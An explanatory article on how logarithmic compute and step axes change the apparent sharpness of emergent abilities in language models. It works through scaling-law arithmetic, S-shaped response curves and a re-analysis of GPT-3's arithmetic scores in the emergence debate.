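# How logarithmic axes change the apparent speed at which AI capabilities emerge

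## What scaling curves show and how their axes work

A scaling curve plots an AI model's performance against the resources used to train it. The vertical axis shows a score, such as the share of arithmetic questions a language model answers correctly, or a measure of error. The horizontal axis shows the number of arithmetic operations used in training, the size of the model, the amount of training text, or the number of updates made to the model so far. Researchers draw these curves to compare models, plan bigger ones and estimate what those will be able to do.

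The horizontal axis is usually logarithmic, so equal distances on it represent equal multiples. The stretch from 1 to 10 is as wide as the stretch from 10 to 100, and each such tenfold increase is called a decade. There are good reasons to use this scale, but it affects how sudden an improvement looks. Readers judge steepness by distance on the page, and a centimetre at the right of the chart can represent far more computing than a centimetre at the left.

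### Parameters, tokens, steps and compute

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text. Its parameters are the numbers inside the network that training adjusts to improve the predictions. The text is divided into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. In each training step, the training program feeds the model a batch of tokens and adjusts all the parameters once. A checkpoint is a copy of the parameters saved at some step, which researchers can test later.

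Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that training took. Researchers seldom count the operations one by one. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, estimate the total as

$$C \approx 6ND,$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of tokens. The 6 comes from two passes through the network. As a token goes forward, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. The backward pass, which works out how to change each parameter, costs about twice as much and so adds four. Since the number of tokens is the batch size $B$ times the number of steps $S$, the same estimate is $C \approx 6NBS$.

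*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, applies this arithmetic to a model with 12.85 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens and gets 2.31 × 10²² operations. The calculation leaves out the attention operation, which typically accounts for less than 10% of the total. A 10% error would move a point by about four hundredths of a decade. GPU time is another possible measure, but *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026) uses the formula instead, because the operations a run actually performs vary with implementation details.

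Compute and parameter count can rank models in opposite orders. *ÜberWeb* (2026) estimates that training Qwen3-8B, which has 8 billion parameters, on 36 trillion tokens took 1.7 × 10²⁴ operations. That is more than five times the compute used to train the largest GPT-3 model, which has more than 20 times as many parameters. Some newer models use only a fraction of their parameters on any one token, and for these the formula counts only the active parameters. Trinity Large, for example, has 400 billion parameters, of which 13 billion are active.

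### Many models or one

Each point on an across-model plot is a separately trained model, while the points on a single-run plot are checkpoints of one model. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) presents a suite of models for making both kinds of plot, in eight sizes from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. Every model saw its data in the same order. Each run lasted 143,000 steps of about 2.1 million tokens and produced 154 checkpoints: one at the start, ten at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 512, and one every thousand steps.

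Model size and batch size normally stay fixed within a single training run, so compute grows in proportion to steps, and relabelling the axis from one to the other doesn't change the curve's shape. Across models, switching from one measure of scale to another can change the shape. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) point out in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* that Chinchilla has a quarter as many parameters as Gopher, another DeepMind model, but used similar training compute.

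A jump also means something different on each plot. In a single run, one network went from failing to succeeding. On an across-model plot, one finished model fails and a bigger one succeeds, but no network went through the jump, and the chart-maker drew the line between the two results. A checkpoint is also not equivalent to a smaller finished model. For example, Kaplan and colleagues usually shrank the updates gradually to zero by the end of a run, so a checkpoint from halfway through differs from a model whose training they had planned to stop there.

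### The same points on two axes

The GPT-3 family is a convenient example because all eight models trained on 300 billion tokens, and Wei and colleagues list the compute for each. Suppose a chart is 100 millimetres wide, with the largest model at the right edge. The linear axis starts at zero. The logarithmic axis must start above zero, because dividing by ten repeatedly never reaches zero, so here it starts at the smallest model.

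| Parameters | Training compute (operations) | Linear axis (mm from left) | Logarithmic axis (mm from left) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 2.25 × 10²⁰ | 0.07 | 0 |
| 350 million | 6.41 × 10²⁰ | 0.2 | 14 |
| 760 million | 1.37 × 10²¹ | 0.4 | 25 |
| 1.3 billion | 2.38 × 10²¹ | 0.8 | 33 |
| 2.7 billion | 4.77 × 10²¹ | 1.5 | 42 |
| 6.7 billion | 1.20 × 10²² | 3.8 | 55 |
| 13 billion | 2.31 × 10²² | 7.4 | 64 |
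| 175 billion | 3.14 × 10²³ | 100 | 100 |

Seven of the eight models fall within the first 7.4 millimetres of the linear axis but spread over 64 millimetres of the logarithmic axis. The gap between the 13-billion-parameter and 175-billion-parameter models, which covers more than nine tenths of the compute range, shrinks from 93 millimetres on the linear axis to 36 on the logarithmic one.

Plots of a single training run behave the same way. In Pythia models with 2.8 billion parameters or more, Biderman and colleagues found that after step 65,000, accuracy on a task began to depend on how often the relevant terms had occurred in the training data. That step is 45% of the way through the run, but 93% of the way across a logarithmic axis running from step 1 to the end. The second half of training takes up 6% of the axis, while the first 512 steps, about a third of one percent of the run, take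 up more than half.

### What a straight line means

Either axis can be linear or logarithmic, which gives four kinds of chart. A straight line is a different law of growth on each.

| Horizontal axis | Vertical axis | Straight line | Kind of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| linear | linear | $y = a + bx$ | linear: each added unit of $x$ adds $b$ to $y$ |
| logarithmic | linear | $y = a + b\log_{10}x$ | logarithmic: each tenfold increase in $x$ adds $b$ to $y$ |
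| linear | logarithmic | $\log_{10}y = a + bx$ | exponential: each added unit of $x$ multiplies $y$ by $10^b$ |
| logarithmic | logarithmic | $\log_{10}y = a + b\log_{10}x$ | power law: each tenfold increase in $x$ multiplies $y$ by $10^b$ |

Most charts of AI capabilities are log-x charts. A straight rising line on one means that each further point takes more compute than the last. If a model family gains 10 points each time compute grows tenfold, the 10 points between 10²² and 10²³ operations take 9 × 10²² extra operations, and the next 10 points take ten times that. A score that rises linearly with model size curves upward on a log-x chart. Mind Matters' *A Graph Can Tell a Story* (2023) uses this example, with accuracy equal to 25 + 0.3 times the number of parameters, to argue that the axis produces an illusion.

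Compute grows exponentially over time, so it belongs on the third kind of chart, with years on the horizontal axis and compute on a logarithmic vertical axis. *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard from the research group Epoch AI, shows that the compute used for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. On this chart, that growth is a straight line rising 0.7 of a decade each year, where a decade is a tenfold increase.

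The classic result about loss is a power law. Loss measures prediction error, and it is low when the model gave a high probability to the token that came next. Kaplan and colleagues found that when they split each compute budget optimally between model size and training, loss was proportional to compute to the power −0.05. Ten times the compute therefore multiplies loss by 10⁻⁰·⁰⁵, or about 0.89, which is an 11% reduction. Halving the loss would take 2²⁰ times the compute, or about a million times as much.

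### Why researchers use logarithmic axes

The simplest reason to use a logarithmic axis for compute is the wide range of values. The models that Wei and colleagues list run from a tiny version of Google's LaMDA, at 3.3 × 10¹⁸ operations, to the largest version of Google's PaLM, at 2.5 × 10²⁴, a span of nearly six orders of magnitude. Later models extend the range further, with xAI's Grok 4 at about 5 × 10²⁶ by Epoch AI's estimate. On a linear chart 100 millimetres wide that ended at Grok 4, the largest GPT-3 model would be 0.06 millimetres from the left edge, and every smaller one would overlap it. Developers also tend to choose model sizes by multiples. Across the first seven GPT-3 models, compute grew by a factor of between 1.7 and 2.9 at each step.

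The other reason is the power law itself. Some of the trends in Kaplan and colleagues' work hold over more than seven decades, and on two logarithmic axes a power law is a line that a researcher can fit to small, cheap models and extend to an expensive one. There are conditions. Zhao and Ren (2026), in *Foundations of the Scaling Law*, write the law as

$$L(X) - L_\infty = A X^{-\alpha},$$

where $X$ is parameters, tokens or compute, $A$ is a constant, $\alpha$ is the exponent, and $L_\infty$ is a floor, the error that would remain however large $X$ became. What follows a straight line is the loss above the floor, so a wrong guess about the floor bends the line. The law also covers only a middle stretch, with a plateau at either end. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) accordingly treats it as a local empirical model, because different experiments give different slopes.

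This second reason is weaker for capability charts because it concerns loss, plotted on two logarithmic axes. A benchmark score runs from 0 to 100%, usually on an ordinary vertical axis, and the power law for loss does not imply that accuracy follows a simple curve against the logarithm of compute. For capability charts, the main justification for a logarithmic compute axis is therefore the range of compute the models cover.

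### Emergent abilities and grokking

Wei and colleagues define an emergent ability as one that smaller models lack and larger models have. On a scaling curve this looks like a flat stretch at the level of random guessing, then a rise well above it. One of their examples is a set of addition, subtraction and multiplication problems from BIG-Bench, a crowd-sourced collection of more than 200 tests. GPT-3 models score close to zero on these problems across a wide range of compute, then performance jumps with the 13-billion-parameter model, at about 2 × 10²² operations.

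That definition doesn't specify a rate of change. An ability could satisfy it by improving gradually over a hundredfold increase in compute, provided the small models had none of it. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) introduces the idea of speed through two marks of emergence drawn from the earlier literature. The first is sharpness, a seemingly instantaneous change from absent to present. The second is unpredictability, meaning that nobody could have foreseen the scale at which the change would come. The paper argues that abilities appear sharp and unpredictable mainly because of the choice of score.

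Sharpness and unpredictability don't always occur together, since a gradual rise can be unexpected even when a steep one is predicted. Wei's *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* emphasizes unpredictability, and its first reason for interest in emergent abilities is that they can't easily be predicted by extrapolating from smaller models. The amount of compute at which an ability appears also varies between models. PaLM's 62-billion-parameter version beats random guessing on 14 BIG-Bench tasks where the largest GPT-3 and LaMDA models do not, although it used less compute than either. Sharpness describes the shape of a curve, so it depends on the axis. Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* specifies that the sharp increase it describes as typical appears on a plot with compute on a log scale.

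Grokking is generalization to unseen data that comes long after a model has fitted its training data. In the best-known example, from *Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022), a small network learning division in modular arithmetic was nearly perfect on its training examples within 1,000 steps, but took close to a million to do as well on examples it had not seen. Grokking is easy to confuse with abrupt learning, in which the training loss itself plateaus and then drops. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) explicitly distinguishes the two.

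### "How fast" needs a unit

The gap between the two largest GPT-3 models, with 13 billion and 175 billion parameters, depends on how it is measured. The larger model used 2.9 × 10²³ more training operations, a difference more than twelve times the smaller model's total. That is a 13.6-fold increase, or a little over one decade on a logarithmic axis. Both models were trained on 300 billion tokens, so there is no gap in the amount of training data. At the fivefold yearly growth that Epoch AI reports for the frontier, a 13.6-fold increase takes about 19 months, but OpenAI presented both models in the same paper, so there was no actual wait. If the larger model has an ability that the smaller one lacks, each of these measures describes the interval in which it appeared.

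Progress within a single training run is naturally measured in steps. In *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, Hong and Hong (2025) test whether a transition is still visible on a linear step axis, without the logarithmic rescaling common in earlier work. They trained a 3.6-million-parameter model on Shakespeare and report a transition early in training in statistics of the words the model produces. The ordinary loss curves show no such break. The study covers one very small model and uses measures chosen to detect transitions, so it is weak evidence about large models, but it does show that an abrupt change can be visible without a logarithmic axis.

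The width of a gain can be measured as a ratio of inputs or as a difference between them. The 10–90 ratio is the input at which 90% of the gain has arrived divided by the input at which 10% has. The 10–90 difference is the first of those inputs minus the second. Suppose one ability goes from 10% to 90% of its gain between 10²⁰ and 10²¹ operations, and another does so between 10²⁴ and 10²⁵. Both have a 10–90 ratio of 10, so the two climbs are equally wide on a chart with a logarithmic x-axis. But their 10–90 differences are 9 × 10²⁰ and 9 × 10²⁴ operations, so the second climb took ten thousand times as much additional compute.

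## How a logarithmic horizontal axis changes slope and shape

Let $y$ be a model's score and $x$ the number of training steps or operations behind it. On a linear axis, the steepness of the curve is $dy/dx$, the gain per extra step. On a logarithmic axis, distance across the page is $\log_{10}x$, so the steepness is the gain per decade. A short move of $d(\log_{10}x)$ decades along the axis covers $x\ln(10)\,d(\log_{10}x)$ steps, and therefore

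$$\frac{dy}{d(\log_{10}x)} = x\,\ln(10)\,\frac{dy}{dx},$$

where $\ln(10)$ is about 2.3. The distortion comes from the factor $x$. A model that gains one point every 1,000 steps has a slope of 2.3 points per decade at step 1,000 and 230 points per decade at step 100,000. It improves at the same pace throughout, but the line on the chart becomes a hundred times steeper. The same gain per step looks steeper the later it comes.

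By this identity, a curve bends upward on a log-x chart as long as $dy/dx$ falls more slowly than $1/x$, because the slope there is proportional to $x$ times $dy/dx$. The line is straight if the gain per step halves every time the number of steps doubles, and it curves upward if the gain falls by less than half, even though each step brings less than the one before.

### The same 2,000 steps, early and late

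Suppose two abilities each take 2,000 steps to appear. The first appears between steps 1,000 and 3,000, which span $\log_{10}(3) = 0.48$ of a decade on a logarithmic axis. The second appears between steps 99,000 and 101,000, which span 0.009 of a decade, so its rise looks about 55 times as steep.

A logarithmic axis from 1 to 10⁶ steps spans six decades. On a chart 100 millimetres wide, the early rise takes up 8 millimetres and the late one about 0.14. The last decade, from step 100,000 to the end, takes up one sixth of the width although it contains 90% of the training steps.

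A linear axis of the same width would give each rise 0.2 millimetres, so both would look like vertical jumps. The late rise is therefore only slightly narrower on the logarithmic axis, but the early rise looks very different on the two axes. On a linear axis ending at step $T$, each step takes up $1/T$ of the width. On a logarithmic axis from 1 to $T$, a step near $x$ takes up about $1/(x\ln T)$. For a million-step run, the two are equal near step 72,000. Before that point, a short rise looks gentler on the logarithmic axis. After it, a short rise looks steeper there, by a factor that reaches 13.8 at the end of the run.

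The effect is easiest to see with a slow late gain. An improvement spread evenly over the last 900,000 steps takes up 90 millimetres of the linear chart's width and 17 millimetres of the logarithmic chart's.

### A straight line that looks like a threshold

The straight-line example from Mind Matters, by the economist Gary Smith, uses model size instead of steps. Accuracy in percent is

$$Y = 25 + 0.3X,$$

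where $X$ is the number of parameters in billions. By the slope identity, the gain per decade is about $0.69X$ points, so on a log-x chart the line is ten times steeper at 100 billion parameters than at 10 billion. Accuracy goes from 25.3% at 1 billion parameters to 28% at 10 billion and 55% at 100 billion. On the page that is a nearly flat stretch followed by a steep climb, and a reader could easily take the bend for a threshold.

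The chart-maker has to choose where the horizontal axis begins, and a lower starting point makes the flat stretch look flatter and the bend sharper. If the axis runs from 1 billion to 100 billion parameters, the first half of the width shows a gain of 2.7 points. If it starts at 1 million instead, the first four fifths of the width show a gain of only 3 points, and the last fifth shows a gain of 27.

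Toxicologists have met the same problem with dose–response charts. *Nonlinearity and thresholds in dose–response relationships for carcinogenicity* (2005) warns that a logarithmic dose axis bends a straight line upward, that readers can mistake the bend for a threshold, and that the effect is strongest when the axis includes a wide range of low doses.

Researchers who put carbon nanoparticles into the lungs of mice reported that inflammation became evident only above a threshold of about 20 square centimetres of particle surface. Their fitted curve was straight on a logarithmic axis only above about 80 square centimetres, where the response was already levelling off. *In Search of the Most Relevant Parameter for Quantifying Lung Inflammatory Response* (Wittmaack, 2006) replotted the low doses on a linear axis and found no sign of a threshold. In a similar experiment on rats, a straight line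 through the points on a logarithmic axis suggests a threshold of about 7 square centimetres, but the data are also consistent with a response that grows in proportion to dose from the start. The rat example is weaker evidence because it has only three doses for each particle size and Wittmaack fitted the curves by eye.

Wittmaack adds that a linear plot can rule out a threshold only if the measurements at low doses are accurate enough. The same condition applies to Smith's line. Smith argues that anyone could predict the large models' scores perfectly by extrapolating from the small models' scores. That is true of exact values from the formula, but accuracy rises by only 0.27 percentage points between 0.1 billion and 1 billion parameters. On a test of 1,000 questions, the standard error at 25% accuracy is about 1.4 points, so the small models' scores would look flat on either axis. Whether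 Smith's argument refutes published claims of emergence depends on the real scores.

### Diminishing returns that look like take-off

Smith's line also has an obvious flaw, since it passes 100% accuracy at 250 billion parameters. After readers pointed this out, he replaced it in Mind Matters' *An Illusion of Emergence, Part 2* with a curve that levels off. The new curve shows diminishing returns on a linear axis, with each added billion parameters raising accuracy less than the last, but on a logarithmic axis accuracy seems to rise sharply once models pass 10 billion parameters.

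The reversal doesn't depend on Smith's choice of formula. Take, for instance,

$$Y = 25 + \frac{75X}{250+X},$$

which starts out with the same slope as the straight line and levels off at 100%.

| Parameters (billions) | Accuracy (%) | Gain per added billion at that size (points) | Gain since the previous row (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 25.03 | 0.300 | – |
| 1 | 25.3 | 0.298 | 0.27 |
| 10 | 27.9 | 0.277 | 2.6 |
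| 100 | 46.4 | 0.153 | 18.5 |
| 1,000 | 85.0 | 0.012 | 38.6 |
| 10,000 | 98.2 | 0.0002 | 13.2 |

The gain per added billion parameters falls with each row of the table. The gain per tenfold increase grows until models reach hundreds of billions of parameters, because each tenfold increase adds more parameters than the last, and at first this outweighs the shrinking gain per parameter. On a chart with a logarithmic horizontal axis, this curve is steepest at 250 billion parameters, where an added billion yields a quarter of the gain it did at the start.

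Smith grants that both of his graphs are "sensible", since going from 1,000 billion parameters to 2,000 billion is likely to help more than going from 1 billion to 2 billion. The formula above behaves this way. Going from 1 billion to 2 billion adds 0.3 points, going from 1,000 billion to 1,001 billion adds 0.012, and going from 1,000 billion to 2,000 billion adds 6.7. The gain from an added billion is therefore about 25 times smaller at 1,000 billion parameters than at 1 billion, although the gain from a doubling is about 22 times larger. A growing gain from each doubling doesn't mean that each added parameter helps more.

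### One S-shaped curve on two axes

That formula belongs to a family of curves that saturate, or level off at a maximum:

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{1+(K/x)^B}.$$

Here $f$ is the share of the total gain made so far, $K$ is the input at which half the gain has been made, and $B$ sets the steepness. The example above has $B = 1$ and $K = 250$. Biochemists call this curve the Hill function, and it came from work on how oxygen binds to haemoglobin (Zhang, Bhattacharya and Andersen, 2013, *Ultrasensitive response motifs*). In AI, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025, *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*) fit it to training runs in which a model learns from scores on its own attempts, and *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) calls it a "log-sigmoid" law.

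The name fits, because against $\log x$ the function is an ordinary S-shaped logistic curve, symmetrical about its midpoint. Its slope per decade is

$$\frac{df}{d(\log_{10}x)} = B\,\ln(10)\,f(1-f).$$

The product $f(1-f)$ is largest when $f$ is one half, so on a logarithmic axis the curve gets steeper until half the gain has occurred, for any value of $B$.

Dividing by $x\ln(10)$ gives the slope on a linear axis, $\frac{B}{x}f(1-f)$. The extra $1/x$ moves the steepest point earlier. Setting the derivative of this slope to zero gives $B(1-2f) = 1$, which puts the inflection point at

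$$f = \frac{B-1}{2B}.$$

With $B = 2$ the curve stops speeding up after a quarter of the gain, and with $B = 4$ after three eighths. If $B$ is 1 or less, the curve is steepest at the start and slows down from there. Lutz, Lutz and Andersen write in *Dose-Incidence Relationships Derived from Superposition of Distributions of Individual Susceptibility* that a $B = 1$ curve becomes S-shaped "simply by data transformation" when plotted against the logarithm of dose. An S-shape on a log-x chart is therefore not evidence that progress per step ever accelerated.

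The formula also shows how false thresholds arise. If a reader extends the steepest part of the S on a logarithmic axis downward as a straight line, the line reaches zero at $x = Ke^{-2/B}$, which is about 14% of $K$ when $B = 1$. This point can look like a threshold, but the curve has already made 12% of its gain there, for every value of $B$.

A curve can also start late without a logarithmic axis. *Input-output relations in biological systems* compares exponents $B$ of 1, 2, 4 and 8. At $B = 1$ the output grows in proportion to the input from the start, while at higher exponents it hardly grows until the input is fairly large. The input needed for 1% of the gain is 0.01 of $K$ when $B = 1$ but 0.56 of $K$ when $B = 8$, so the curve for $B = 8$ has a long flat stretch even on a linear chart.

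Solving the formula for $x$ gives $x = K\left(\frac{f}{1-f}\right)^{1/B}$. One tenth of the gain is complete at $x = K \cdot 9^{-1/B}$ and nine tenths at $x = K \cdot 9^{1/B}$, so the 10–90 ratio is $81^{1/B}$.

| $B$ | 10–90 ratio | Width on a logarithmic axis (decades) | 10–90 difference | Share of gain at which the curve stops speeding up on a linear axis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81 | 1.91 | 8.89 $K$ | never speeds up |
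| 2 | 9 | 0.95 | 2.67 $K$ | 25% |
| 4 | 3 | 0.48 | 1.15 $K$ | 37.5% |
| 8 | 1.7 | 0.24 | 0.56 $K$ | 44% |

The ratio depends only on $B$, while the difference is also proportional to $K$. If two abilities have the same $B$ but one has a $K$ a thousand times larger, their curves have the same shape and width on a log-x chart and sit three decades apart. On a linear chart, the curve with the larger $K$ is a thousand times wider.

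Although this curve is symmetrical on a logarithmic axis, that axis isn't the natural one for every process. Lutz and colleagues modelled cells that divide once a hormone occupies enough of their receptors. Occupancy follows the $B = 1$ curve, and the share needed varies from cell to cell along a bell curve. They checked whether the proportion of dividing cells looked more like a standard symmetrical S when plotted against dose or against the logarithm of dose. When the average cell needed half its receptors occupied, the logarithmic axis gave a far better fit, with an error of 0.5 against 15.1. When the average cell needed only a fifth, the linear axis did better, with an error of 9.5 against 13.9, even though the underlying mechanism was the same.

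### Early changes on a linear axis

A linear axis produces the reverse error by squeezing early transitions against the origin, so they look instantaneous. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) tests Pythia models at 27 of their checkpoints, including twelve from the first 1,000 steps. On a linear axis 100 millimetres wide, those twelve fall within the first 0.7 millimetres.

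Suppose a score climbs steadily from step 128 to step 512 of such a run. On the linear chart, the climb is 0.3 millimetres wide, so a reader would conclude that the model acquired the ability at once or had it almost from the start. On a logarithmic axis starting at step 1, the same climb is 12 millimetres wide and includes three checkpoints. A climb from step 30,000 to step 120,000 is also a fourfold increase, so it is 12 millimetres wide on the logarithmic chart too, but it is 63 millimetres wide on the linear one. For a run of this length, a short rise near step 12,000 has about the same width on both charts.

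A logarithmic axis can show early training in detail only if researchers saved early checkpoints. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) describes a small network trained for 150,000 steps. The researchers saved a checkpoint every 100 steps and others at logarithmic intervals, 2,203 in total, to capture both rapid early changes and gradual later ones. The regular schedule alone would have left no checkpoints between step 0 and step 100, a stretch that fills 39% of a logarithmic axis running from step 1 to step 150,000.

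### What the ratio and the difference measure

The 10–90 ratio is $x_{90}/x_{10}$ and the 10–90 difference is $x_{90}-x_{10}$, where $x_{10}$ and $x_{90}$ are the horizontal-axis values at which the score has made 10% and 90% of its total gain. The gain is measured from the starting level, so on a test where guessing scores 25% and the best models approach 100%, these points are scores of 32.5% and 92.5%. In the saturating example, models reach those scores at 28 billion and 2,250 billion parameters, which gives a ratio of 81 and a difference of about 2,220 billion parameters. Neither measure works until the score has levelled off, because the 90% point depends on the final level.

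The ratio $x_{90}/x_{10}$ is how many times larger a model or a budget must become for an ability to go from barely present to nearly complete. It is useful when each new model is some multiple of the last. The difference $x_{90} - x_{10}$ is the extra budget needed, or how much longer a run must continue. For example, a rise with $x_{10}$ at step 128 and $x_{90}$ at step 512 has a ratio of 4, as does a rise from step 30,000 to step 120,000. If a run completes one step per second, the first rise takes about six minutes and the second takes 25 hours, so someone watching the run for a new ability would have far less time to notice the first.

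Electronic engineers usually describe how fast a signal switches by its rise time, which is a difference, while biochemists prefer the ratio and convert it into a steepness exponent. *Ultrasensitivity in signaling cascades revisited* gives this exponent as $\log(81)/\log(x_{90}/x_{10})$, so a ratio of 4 corresponds to $B \approx 3.2$.

A ratio of 9 is a useful benchmark because perfectly steady progress from zero makes a tenth of its gain by a tenth of the total input and nine tenths by nine tenths. A ratio below 9 means that the middle 80% of the gain came at a faster average pace per step than the first 10%, and a ratio above 9 means that it came more slowly. On a logarithmic axis, steady progress makes the middle 80% of its gain within 0.95 of a decade, about a sixth of the width of a six-decade chart, so it can look like a sudden take-off.

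Unlike the difference between two step counts, their ratio also depends on where the counting starts. Developers often train a model in stages and restart the step count at each one. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* includes checkpoints from OLMo 3, an open language model. Its first stage ended at step 1,413,814, and its second stage has a separate count that runs to 47,600. A rise between steps 1,000 and 4,000 of the second stage has a ratio of 4 and spans 0.6 of a decade. Counted from the start of the first stage, the same 3,000 steps have a ratio of 1.002 and span less than a thousandth of a decade.

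## The dispute over sudden abilities in larger models

Wei and colleagues plotted their scaling curves on logarithmic horizontal axes, and in 2023 critics began to argue that this choice of axis had created the jumps in the curves. Gary Smith argued this in March 2023, using the constructed straight line described above. In May, Carter (2023) replotted GPT-3's arithmetic scores on a linear axis in *There are no “emergent abilities” in LLMs*. Mario Aoun, a researcher in cognitive informatics, drew on that replot in *Why there are no emergent properties in Large Language Models* (Communications of the ACM, 2024).

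### The critics' argument

Put together, the three essays make an argument with four steps:

1. The published curves have a logarithmic horizontal axis.
2. On such an axis, steady growth per parameter looks like a flat stretch followed by a steep climb.
3. On a linear axis, the real scores grow at a nearly constant rate.
4. So there was no threshold, and the small models' scores were enough to predict the large models' scores.

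Steps 1 and 2 are correct. Step 3 is an empirical claim, and Smith gave no evidence for it. He invented his numbers and wrote in Mind Matters that he did not know whether his formula or another better describes real models. Aoun notes that going from 10 billion to 100 billion parameters adds 90 billion parameters but takes up the same width on a logarithmic axis as any other tenfold increase. He then says that on a linear axis the rate of change "will appear almost constant", citing Carter. Carter's replot is therefore the only evidence for step 3.

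Carter replotted GPT-3's results on an arithmetic test because they looked like the steepest rise in Wei and colleagues' charts. On a linear axis, he found the relationship between parameters and accuracy "fairly linear". He inferred that the other tasks would also be gradual, but he did not replot them.

Aoun also argues that larger models have seen more sums with their answers, because they need more training text. This does not explain GPT-3's results, because all eight models trained on the same number of tokens. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* also reports that a search of the training data for the test's three-digit problems found 17 of the 2,000 additions and 2 of the 2,000 subtractions. Many of the largest model's wrong answers came from failing to carry a 1, which suggests that it was attempting the calculation.

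### Wei's replies

Wei answered the critics in a blog post. He replotted the same arithmetic test on a linear axis and reported that the spike from 7 billion to 13 billion parameters was still there, though harder to read. He also argued that a logarithmic axis is the normal choice because developers increase model size by multiples. Google's PaLM models have 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters, a roughly eightfold increase at each step. LaMDA's sizes roughly double at each step.

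If the replot is right, growth per parameter was not constant, so step 3 fails. The point about model sizes is a good reason to use a logarithmic axis to estimate what the next model in a series will gain, but it is irrelevant to the critics' claim that scores rose steadily with each added parameter.

### GPT-3's arithmetic scores on both axes

The appendix to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* lists the accuracy of all eight models on ten arithmetic tasks, which lets readers check both sides' claims. Each task has 2,000 random problems, and only an exactly correct answer counts. The scores below are percentages from tests with 50 worked examples in the prompt. Wei and Carter plotted a similar BIG-Bench test with two examples in the prompt, so their figures differ somewhat from these.

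| Parameters | 2-digit addition | 3-digit addition | 4-digit addition | 2-digit multiplication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 2.0 | 0.15 | 0 | 1.35 |
| 350 million | 4.1 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 2.9 |
| 760 million | 3.5 | 0.30 | 0 | 2.7 |
| 1.3 billion | 4.5 | 0.55 | 0 | 2.85 |
| 2.7 billion | 8.9 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 4.25 |
| 6.7 billion | 11.9 | 0.90 | 0.15 | 6.1 |
| 13 billion | 55.5 | 8.4 | 0.40 | 7.05 |
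| 175 billion | 100 | 80.4 | 25.5 | 29.2 |

On a linear axis, the slope is each gain divided by the number of parameters added; on a logarithmic axis, it is the gain divided by the number of doublings. The next table lists both slopes for three of the tasks, with gains in percentage points.

| Interval (billions of parameters) | 2-digit addition, per billion | 2-digit addition, per doubling | 3-digit addition, per billion | 3-digit addition, per doubling | 2-digit multiplication, per billion | 2-digit multiplication, per doubling |
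|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.125 to 0.35 | 9.3 | 1.4 | 1.3 | 0.2 | 6.9 | 1.0 |
| 0.35 to 0.76 | −1.5 | −0.5 | −0.37 | −0.1 | −0.5 | −0.2 |
| 0.76 to 1.3 | 1.9 | 1.3 | 0.46 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 1.3 to 2.7 | 3.1 | 4.2 | 0.14 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| 2.7 to 6.7 | 0.75 | 2.3 | 0.04 | 0.1 | 0.46 | 1.4 |
| 6.7 to 13 | 6.9 | 45.6 | 1.19 | 7.8 | 0.15 | 1.0 |
| 13 to 175 | 0.27 | 11.9 | 0.44 | 19.2 | 0.14 | 5.9 |

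The rates in the first few rows are noisy because each interval covers only a fraction of a billion parameters. The 9.3 at the top left, for instance, comes from a gain of about two percentage points.

Wei is right about the spike in three-digit addition. The gain per added billion parameters rises from 0.04 points in the interval before 6.7 billion to 1.19 in the interval after it. Given sampling error, the true earlier rate could be as high as about 0.2, but the increase would still be sixfold. The gain in two-digit addition also rises at that point, from 0.75 to 6.9 points per billion. These bends remain on a linear axis, so growth was not close to constant.

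The critics are right about the next interval, from 13 billion to 175 billion parameters. Three-digit addition gains 0.44 points per added billion, while the rate in the previous interval was more than two and a half times as high. The gain per doubling more than doubles, so the line keeps getting steeper on a logarithmic axis. Yet many accounts single out this interval. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* describes a "significant jump" there, and *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) says that the 13-billion-parameter model, at the end of the previous interval, "improves only slightly" to 8%, while the largest model "suddenly reaches 80%".

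Multiplication best fits the critics' description. From 1.3 billion parameters onwards, the gain per added billion falls from 1.0 points to 0.46 and then to 0.15, and stays near that level up to 175 billion. A logarithmic axis makes the same scores appear to take off, because they rise by about one point per doubling of parameters at first and by almost six points later.

Four-digit addition gets steeper on both axes in the last interval, where its gain per added billion parameters rises from 0.04 to 0.15 points. Wei and colleagues list four- and five-digit arithmetic as emerging only at 175 billion parameters. Several other abilities on their list, such as truthful question answering in the Gopher family, also appear only in the largest model tested. In those cases the whole rise is a single line segment between the last two points, so changing the axis cannot show how steep the climb was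 between them.

So step 3 of the critics' argument holds for multiplication among the larger models but not for addition. Carter's generalization from one steep curve to all the others fails even among GPT-3's arithmetic tasks.

### Why the linear chart looked straight

Carter's chart did look nearly straight, and the three-digit addition scores show how that can happen. A least-squares line through all eight scores accounts for 99.8% of their variance. But it predicts 3.1% for the 6.7-billion-parameter model, which scored 0.9%, and 6.0% for the 13-billion-parameter model, which scored 8.4%. On a chart 100 millimetres square, each error is only about two millimetres high, and the seven smaller models all fall within the first 7.4 millimetres of the width.

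The largest model, with 175 billion parameters, almost completely determines where the fitted line goes. Its leverage, a measure of a point's pull on the line that cannot exceed 1, is 0.995, so the line has to pass close to that model's score whatever the smaller models do. A high share of explained variance is therefore poor evidence of steady growth when one model is more than 13 times as large as the next. For two-digit addition, the same method gives 17.5% at 13 billion parameters, which is 38 percentage points below the measured score of 55.5%.

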